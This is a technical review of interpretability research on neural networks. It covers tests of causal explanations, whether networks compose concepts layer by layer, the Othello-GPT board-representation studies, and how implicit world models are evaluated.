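### What a pass and a failure mean

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats all these methods as part of one theory, but in practice they can give conflicting results for the same story.

| Test | What a pass supports | How a wrong story can pass | How a good story can fail |
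|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | Changing the matched part changes the output as the program predicts | The part holds the ingredients of a variable, not the variable itself | The researcher chose the wrong part or directions |
| Causal scrubbing | Whatever the story leaves out makes little difference to average performance | The story is vague, or errors cancel out | The story is right in outline but omits several minor routes |
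| Circuit criteria | The circuit contains the components the task needs and few others | The components do something other than what the story describes | Average activations put the network in a state it never normally reaches |

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that IIA, as an average, doesn't show where a story fails. A score of 90% could come from occasional errors on every kind of input or from complete failure on one kind. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that interchange interventions use only activations that real inputs produce, so they check a weaker condition than a full match between network and program.

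Vagueness is a particular problem for causal scrubbing. A story in which every detail of the input matters at every step permits no replacements, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A vague story is harder to pass off under interchange interventions, because the program has to predict specific changes in the output. But according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), researchers normally have to write out the whole algorithm before studying the network, which limits the method to tasks for which they can write one.

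Even a specific, false story can get a perfect scrubbing score. Suppose a network adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The story is that the network ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number with a random 1 or −1. In half of cases the number stays the same and the error remains 2. In a quarter of cases a 1 becomes a −1 and the error drops to 0, and in the remaining quarter a −1 becomes a 1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the story recovers 100% of the loss, even though the network uses the last number every time. Comparing the errors input by input would show that the story is false.

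## Do networks build up concepts layer by layer?

Perhaps the best-known functional story about neural networks is that each layer combines simple features from the previous layer into more complex ones. Image networks are supposed to progress from edges to textures, then to parts such as wheels, and finally to whole objects such as cars. Language models are supposed to progress from grammar to meaning. The story contains several claims that could be true or false independently: early layers hold simpler features, networks compose later features out of earlier ones, every layer builds on the last, and harder inputs use more layers.

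### Edges, textures, parts and objects

Much of the support for the image version came from feature visualisation, a set of methods that show what a neuron responds to. Some generate an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, while others highlight the parts of a photograph that activate it. These methods showed that neurons in early layers respond to edges and simple patterns. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) notes that visualisations of later layers often highlight object parts. These pictures don't show that the network builds its part detectors from edge detectors, or that it needs either kind of detector to recognise an object.

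*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata et al., 2021) examined the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, to see how it builds neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. Line detectors in earlier layers excited a curve neuron where their lines ran along its preferred curve and inhibited it where they cut across. The researchers then wrote weights by hand that followed this pattern, and the resulting neurons responded to curves much as the originals did. This is strong evidence that the network builds curves from lines, because the explanation was specific enough to rebuild the mechanism. But it covers only one simple shape in the early part of the network.

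Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea that networks recognise objects by their overall shape. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four image networks sorted these into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it much less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

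The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape 81% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge (2019) had already built networks that couldn't use overall shape. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only as small patches and can't use the spatial relationships between distant patches. Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with the standard ResNet-50 on both sets of images.

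| Largest visible patch | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| No limit (standard ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

*How often the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. Each network trained and tested on the same kind of image.*

A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without assembling parts into a whole object. That doesn't prove that ordinary networks work this way, and later studies found problems with the cat-and-elephant test. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture covered the background as well as the object. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the experimenters gradually blended the texture back into a whitened background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*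 (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) adds that the "textures" also contained pieces of outline, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left it with 83%. A 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, left it with 28%, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, although a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid.

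The comparison with texture isn't quite fair. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates seams that weren't in the network's training images. But both studies suggest that the networks depended less on an object's overall shape than the hierarchy story implies.

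### From grammar to meaning

Older language software often analysed text in stages. It labelled parts of speech, then worked out the sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and then which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported the same order in BERT's layers. For each of eight tasks they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the task's "expected layer" is

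$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}.$$

By this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, roles and reference. Tenney and colleagues also found that individual sentences often didn't follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying its role in the sentence.

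Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found much less order than the average layers had suggested. On every task the biggest improvement came in the first four layers, and on six of the eight it came in the first. A task's expected layer is an average, so it can differ between tasks that improve most at the same layer. If one task improves only at layer 1, while another makes half its improvement there and spreads the rest evenly over all 24 layers, their expected layers are 1 and 6.75. A high expected layer may therefore mean that information is spread across layers rather than that it appears late. Niu and colleagues argue that the results fit equally well with the network processing grammar and meaning in parallel across all its layers.

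They also built a probe that learns which layers and words to rely on, and trained it on ten tasks with 20 random starting points each. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the supposed pipeline was 0.503, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.134 without the two simplest tasks, which concern the length of a sentence and the words in it. Simple surface information came early, but grammar and meaning were not separable by layer. The preferred layer also varied between sentences and between starting points.

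*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the pipeline order in Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, but it also relied on probes. The erasure experiments by Elazar and colleagues provide a causal check, and their results partly conflict with the pipeline order. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although the pipeline puts parts of speech first.

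### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this without having to choose any concepts to look for. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on school maths problems. They then ran it again with one layer skipped, so that the residual stream passed that layer unchanged, and repeated this for each layer in turn. Let $c_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ be what layer $\ell$ normally adds to the stream, and $\bar c_\ell$ what it adds after the skip. The effect on layer $\ell$ is then

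$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar c_\ell \rVert}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means that the intervention had no effect on the later layer. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value across prompts and token positions so that even an occasional dependence would show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers but changed the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore contributed to the predictions mostly without building on one another. In another version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain point in the text and measured the effects after that point. Except for a few at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, so they were probably not computing intermediate results for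 later use.

Logit lens readouts began to converge on the final prediction around the middle of the network, which suggests that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens can be misleading, but the skipping results don't depend on it.

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a larger model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread similar computations over more steps. But this test covered only one pair of models. Across 132 language models, the deeper ones still tended to perform better.

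Some models don't fit the split between halves. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers made little use of what other early layers had computed at earlier tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Most had weak late layers, but in ESM3 the weakest layers were mainly the earliest.

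### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, with each step using the result of the last, longer problems should need more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Using 20 examples at each level, they found that the score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions.

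They also examined individual problems by replacing the residual stream at one token and layer with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the calculation in successive layers, the numbers for later steps should have mattered until deeper layers than the numbers for earlier steps.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. By one measure, the 32-billion-parameter model switched from computing to refining at layer 43 of 64 for common-sense questions and at layer 46 for both school and competition maths. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth. Some measures were unstable, though. One placed the switch in a small model at layers 20, 1 and 24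 on the three tests.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) that averaging over many answer tokens could have hidden a real effect. They wrote stories that link people through chains of two to ten family relationships and end just before a one-word answer, such as "grandson". In some of the larger models they tested (up to 14 billion parameters), the logit lens showed plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also bad at the task. Activation patching showed that models generally began to combine information across tokens earlier when the chain was longer.

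The effect was much clearer after Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of some smaller models on the task. These models used more layers for longer chains, but did worse on chains longer than any in their training, perhaps because they had run out of layers. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for longer calculations, while a Llama model retrained on arithmetic mostly didn't. Networks can evidently learn to use more layers for longer problems, but ordinary training on text seems to produce only a weak version of this behavior.

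Language models can also get more computation by writing out their reasoning, since each new token means another pass through all the layers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to answer immediately solved 45.5% of maths problems with one equation, but only 15.4% of those with seven or more. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 82–88% regardless of the number of equations, and wrote more when there were more of them. This fits the idea that a model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, although problems with more equations may be harder in other ways.

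### Questions with several steps

A network with a fixed number of layers can still carry out short chains of reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good causal evidence for an intermediate step, because the two-step explanation predicted the new answer.

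The model may not always be able to reuse such an intermediate answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced a model's layer 5 activation for the intermediate answer with one for the same entity from a different question. If the model represents the entity the same way wherever it appears, the swap should not change the final answer, but early in training it usually did. The paper argues that models learn to answer new two-step questions as these representations gradually become more alike.

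The layer-by-layer story fits longer questions less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted activations into a separate prompt that led the model to describe them in words. On two-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate answer became readable before the final one. On four-step questions, the final answer was readable from layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate answer only from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model can recall a likely answer from the question as a whole before working through the steps.

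It's less clear how much the model relies on this early recall. In GPT-J, an older model, disrupting early activations did more damage at the last token than at the question's subject, but in Llama 3 it did much less.

Networks can also combine features into a hierarchy within a single layer. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of neurons that were active together within one MLP layer. Groups for JavaScript and Python combined into a broader one for programming, and the days of the week shared a core set of neurons. Early layers tend to hold simpler features, and networks compose some features from others. But most of the language models tested don't build on each layer in turn, and there is little evidence that they use many more layers for harder inputs unless they were trained specifically on the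 task.

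## Does a network trained on Othello moves use an internal board?

It is hard to say exactly what a language model should track when it reads ordinary text. In a board game, a network should track the position, which a short program can work out from the list of moves. Researchers can therefore compare the network's activations with the true position, edit the activations to represent a different position, and calculate which moves would then be legal.

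Researchers have done this most thoroughly with Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the network learned to predict the next token. Its input included no picture of the board and nothing to show that C4 is next to B4. Because the moves were random, learning strategy would not have improved its predictions.

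On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had just memorised games, Li and colleagues used the fact that Black has four possible opening moves. They removed every game that began with one of them, C5, which cuts away a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the network may have met some of the test positions by another route, but it had never seen the test sequences themselves. (A third network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.)

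### Reading the board and changing it

A network could predict legal moves well from a long list of correlations between moves, without keeping track of a board. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network.

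Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% at layer 7. The probes were probably not computing the board themselves, because their error rate on the untrained network never fell below 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. Suppose that C4 holds one of the current player's discs, D4 holds an opposing disc and E4 is empty. Playing E4 would trap the disc on D4, so it is legal. If the network uses its internal board, and an edit to that board changes the disc on D4 to the current player's, the network should stop predicting E4, unless playing there also traps discs in another direction.

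1. The researchers ran the network on part of a game and chose one disc to flip.
2. Starting at layer 4, they adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe reported the board with that disc flipped.
3. They ran the next layer, made the adjustment again, and continued in this way to the last layer.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

Each adjustment used the formula

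$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the activation, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of it, $B'$ is the edited board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from that board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The researchers had to repeat the edit because later layers still had access to unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back.

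If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. They tested 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot.

| Edited position | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Cannot occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

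*Average errors per position, measured against the legal moves on the edited board.*

This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves. The procedure adjusted the activations to change the probe's output, not to produce particular moves, so the predictions didn't have to fit the edited board. The impossible positions are especially informative because the network can't have memorised which moves follow a position that never occurs.

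### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation is linear after all. Earlier probes had been trained to identify each disc's colour. But Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and a move that is legal for Black would be legal for White if every disc changed colour. The network therefore represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

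The linear probes for black and white failed because the direction that means "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't reverse its reading every other turn. A nonlinear probe can if it also detects whose turn it is. With the labels changed to "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for black and white never exceeded 75% in the same comparison.

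Nanda and colleagues also made the edit much simpler. To turn an opposing disc into the current player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. Across 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.723 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 they recorded for the gradient method. The edit still had to cover enough layers to work. They suggest that information from unedited layers persists in the residual stream, or that the network partly undoes the edit.

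In October 2026, Garg re-scored the probes against a baseline that is given which player placed each disc and how long ago, but ignores flips and treats every disc as its original colour. This baseline gets about 80% of squares right, partly because so many are empty. On occupied squares alone, it gets about 65% right.

| What the probe predicts | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
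|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

*Accuracy in Garg's re-scoring. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.46.*

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the headroom, with a ceiling of 1 because the moves fully determine the board. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovers only 45%. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, so these shares are lower bounds.

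If the network uses a code based on alternating turns, its predictions should be worse after a player has no legal move and must pass, because the list of moves doesn't mark passes. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall, but 98.67% just after a pass. That fits the story, although passes may also tend to come in positions that are difficult for other reasons.

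Nanda and colleagues found another direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped, and average errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. They had not expected the network to represent flips separately from the resulting board.

They also found evidence that the network doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. If it did, the correct board should become readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves often became readable first, and increasingly often as the game went on. This was still true when the researchers required only 90% of the board, or only the discs that made each move legal.

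The network still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited late positions, average errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. But the network may also have a simpler method for these positions, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The researchers suggest that it may have more than one circuit for the task, or that it computes a quick estimate in early layers and uses the board to refine it. The probes also became less accurate late in the game, so some of the apparent reversal could reflect a worse representation of the board.

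### How does the network work out the board?

Othello-GPT can't replay the game from the start as a person would, flipping discs one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't simply update the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only in the later layers, too late for the early layers at the next move to use it.

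The way the network identifies occupied squares is one of the easier parts of the calculation to follow. Once a player places a disc on a square, that square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to check whether a move to that square appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass this information along. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% after them.

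Ownership is harder to compute because discs can flip many times. In 2024, researchers proposed that the network computes it with a "bag of heuristics", many simple, fallible rules that each cover a small part of the board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from that research, traces one such rule, which shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network must then correct it. The note leaves open whether the rest of the board calculation works the same way.

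A bachelor's thesis, summarised in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), tested a version of this idea on a larger scale. It first proposed that attention heads copy each disc's owner from earlier moves. Most heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They give more weight to recent moves, and the moves that flipped a disc give the strongest signal of its owner, so the result is roughly the owner after the latest flip. An approximation based on this proposal agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square.

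If attention copies the old board, the MLP layers only have to add the new disc and flip the trapped ones. The thesis proposed that individual neurons do the flipping, each following a rule such as "flip one disc up and to the left if the disc beyond it belongs to the opponent". Once the move is over, the opponent is the player who just moved. One neuron in layer 1 fitted this description very well. The author then looked for neurons matching each possible rule and, for each move, replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with their averages. If the proposal was right, the neurons left unchanged should have flipped the correct discs.

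They did no better than when the author averaged out all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were still active. The author calls this "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. It is mild because the experiment tested one narrow set of rules, and the author had thoroughly checked the code on only one example and thought it might contain a bug. The network might also spread each rule over several neurons, or depend on neurons that the classification missed. Still, one neuron that clearly followed a rule was a poor guide to how the network flips discs in general.

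Rules better explain how the network gets from the board to legal moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree that applies at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as "is D1 theirs?" and "is E2 mine?". In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

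Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons' contributions or replaced them with averages, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The neurons therefore matter to the network's predictions, and the trees capture much of what they contribute.

A second experiment tested the rules more specifically. A move can be legal because of a diagonal, a row or a column. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, and ablated the neurons whose trees responded to the first. If the rules were right, the network would then have trouble with the move when only the first pattern was present, but not when only the second was.

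| Effect on the legal move | First pattern only | Second pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

*Results of ablating the neurons matched to the first pattern, averaged over all 60 squares.*

The neurons mattered more for the pattern they were supposed to detect, as the story predicts. But the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in over 70% of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise it, as Singh and colleagues also say. Their main claim, that the effect was 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control cases, depends on the measure. It holds for the two strictest measures outside the central 4 × 4 squares, but the average fall in probability there was only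 twice as large as in the controls.

All of this is compatible with the claim that the network has an internal board. That claim is about what information the network holds and uses, while the claim about local rules is about how it computes that information and turns it into moves. The board and the rules also depend on each other, since the rule about A4 changes entries on the board and Singh and colleagues' rules take the board as input.

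Local rules count against the stronger story that the network has learned one general procedure for flipping discs and applies it everywhere, but this evidence is ambiguous. The network has no built-in knowledge of which squares are neighbours and has to deal with the whole board at once, so even a perfectly systematic solution might need separate neurons for each square and direction. Inspected one at a time, those neurons would look like a collection of local rules. A better test would be to find positions where the known rules give the wrong answer and see whether the network makes the same mistakes.

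### Other networks and other rules

The basic result holds in more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn to play Othello. Singh and colleagues report that linear board representations appeared in networks this small and were stronger in deeper ones.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the available random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models pretrained on ordinary text had no advantage, and often did worse when trained on fewer games.

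Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' final-layer activations. After they fitted a mapping from one model's activations to another's, the average similarity for random games ranged from about 73% to 97%, depending on the pair and the method. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes and edits. That seems wrong, because two models could also have similar activations if both tracked the move number or the latest few moves. The comparison didn't include edits to the board, and the models, trained on only 20,000 games, still predicted illegal moves 24–38% of the time on random games.

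Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, offer better evidence that the board is more than a by-product of one set of moves and rules. They trained transformers on two games at once, ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In *NoMidFlip*, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour.
- In *DelFlank*, trapped discs disappear, and players can move next to any of their own discs.
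- In *Iago*, the rules are the same, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

To test whether the network had learned a separate board for each game, Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on one game and used its directions to edit the board in another. With NoMidFlip and DelFlank, this worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on that second game, so the networks used largely the same code for the board under both sets of rules. However, the researchers applied each edit at all eight layers and did not fully optimise its strength, so it may have disturbed the network more than necessary.

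The probe directions for Othello and Iago at first looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). After the best rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98. A rotation with this much freedom can make even random directions look similar, but those reached only 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to the network's activations and applied it while the network was processing an ordinary Othello game. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly when they rotated any layer except the last. This tests the shared code causally, and it is much harder to pass by chance than a comparison of probe directions.

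Some openings are legal in both games of a pair but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found activations in the middle layers that represent which game is being played. Steering these activations changed which rules the network applied to such an opening, while a matched control did not.

The same kind of edit works in chess, though not always. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited the internal board of a chess-playing transformer and judged success by the probability it then gave to legal moves. They report that edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders. A failed edit can therefore result from the choice of method, so it doesn't show that the network lacks a board. They also found that the network represents the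 same chess position consistently at different points in a game, so one edit can work at all of those points.

Most of this work concerns board positions, but Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for traces of the rules in Othello-GPT's activations in *From States to Dynamics*. They fed the network games containing three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that was legal only for the other player. Linear probes on layer 5 separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished the three kinds.

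Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and checks whether these shifts change around the suspect move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal move, it ranked the illegal one more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using features from one type of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%.

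These results are only correlational. The network's activations differ after an illegal move, but that could be because the position has become unusual, not because the network represents the broken rule. Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether pushing the activations towards a particular violation makes the network predict illegal moves of that kind.

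## When does an internal state count as a world model?

Researchers can read Othello-GPT's internal board and edit it, and many people describe that board as a world model. The term has no precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes, and people use it for at least three different claims:

- *State*: the network holds a readable record of the current situation, such as the position on a board, and changing the record changes the output to match.
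- *Rules*: the network's predictions follow the correct rules for what can happen in each situation and what situation comes next.
- *Transfer*: the network draws on those states and rules when it learns a new task about the same world.

Evidence for a state doesn't establish the other two. A satnav with a good GPS signal and a bad street map shows the right location but still directs the driver down streets that don't exist.

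Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the original Othello-GPT study, define the term in the state sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). There must be a simple map, such as a linear probe, from the network's activations to a simplified description of the world. That description shouldn't be as easy to read from the input, because then the network needn't have learned anything. Nor should it be as easy to read from the output, because then the task itself would have required the network to compute it. The network's representation of the description should also affect what the network does. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can meet their definition without having learned any rules. Correct behaviour isn't enough, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, and they see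 no use in saying it has a model of the game.

### Testing the rules

Checking that a network's next move is legal can be a misleading test of whether it has learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

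Their own tests use longer continuations. Suppose a piece starts on the first of four squares in a row, and each move takes it one square left (L) or right (R) without leaving the row.

| Moves so far | Current square | Legal next move | Legal next two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | L or R | LR, RL, RR |
| RLR | 2 | L or R | LR, RL, RR |
| RR | 3 | L or R | LL, LR, RL |

The histories R and RLR lead to the same square, so a network that has learned the rules should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this property *compression*. A network that allows RR after R but not after RLR fails the test, even if every move it makes is legal.

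The histories R and RR lead to squares 2 and 3, so the network should tell them apart. This requirement is called *distinction*. Checking only the next move can't show whether the network meets it, because L and R are legal from both squares. The difference appears only after two moves, because RR is legal from square 2 but runs off the end from square 3.

For histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that reach different states, let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but become illegal after $s_2$ at their last move. Let $M(s)$ be the continuations that the network allows after history $s$. One of the two distinction scores is

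$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (M(s_1)\setminus M(s_2))|}{|B|},$$

the share of real differences that the network respects. For continuations of two moves in the example, $B$ contains only RR, so recall is 1 if the network allows RR after R but not after RR, and 0 otherwise. The other score, precision, is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real. In practice, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1%.

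### Taxi routes and forced detours

They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Public taxi records gave only the pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes themselves. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks around the city.

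By the usual measures, all three networks did very well. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 91–99% accuracy. For new pairs of start and destination, they produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

Most of the networks did badly on the compression and distinction tests. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones to force detours, then checked whether it still reached the destination by real streets. They ran the same tests on two of the original Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games.

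| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
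| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

*A perfect score on compression and distinction is 1. The last four columns give the share of routes or games that stayed valid when each move had the stated chance of being replaced.*

The network trained on random walks failed the compression test half the time, although it scored 100% when tested only one turn ahead. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, keeping intersections in their real places and adding a false street only when a route required one. The map included streets labelled northwest that led east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors. However, the network's map was reconstructed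 from its routes, not read from its activations.

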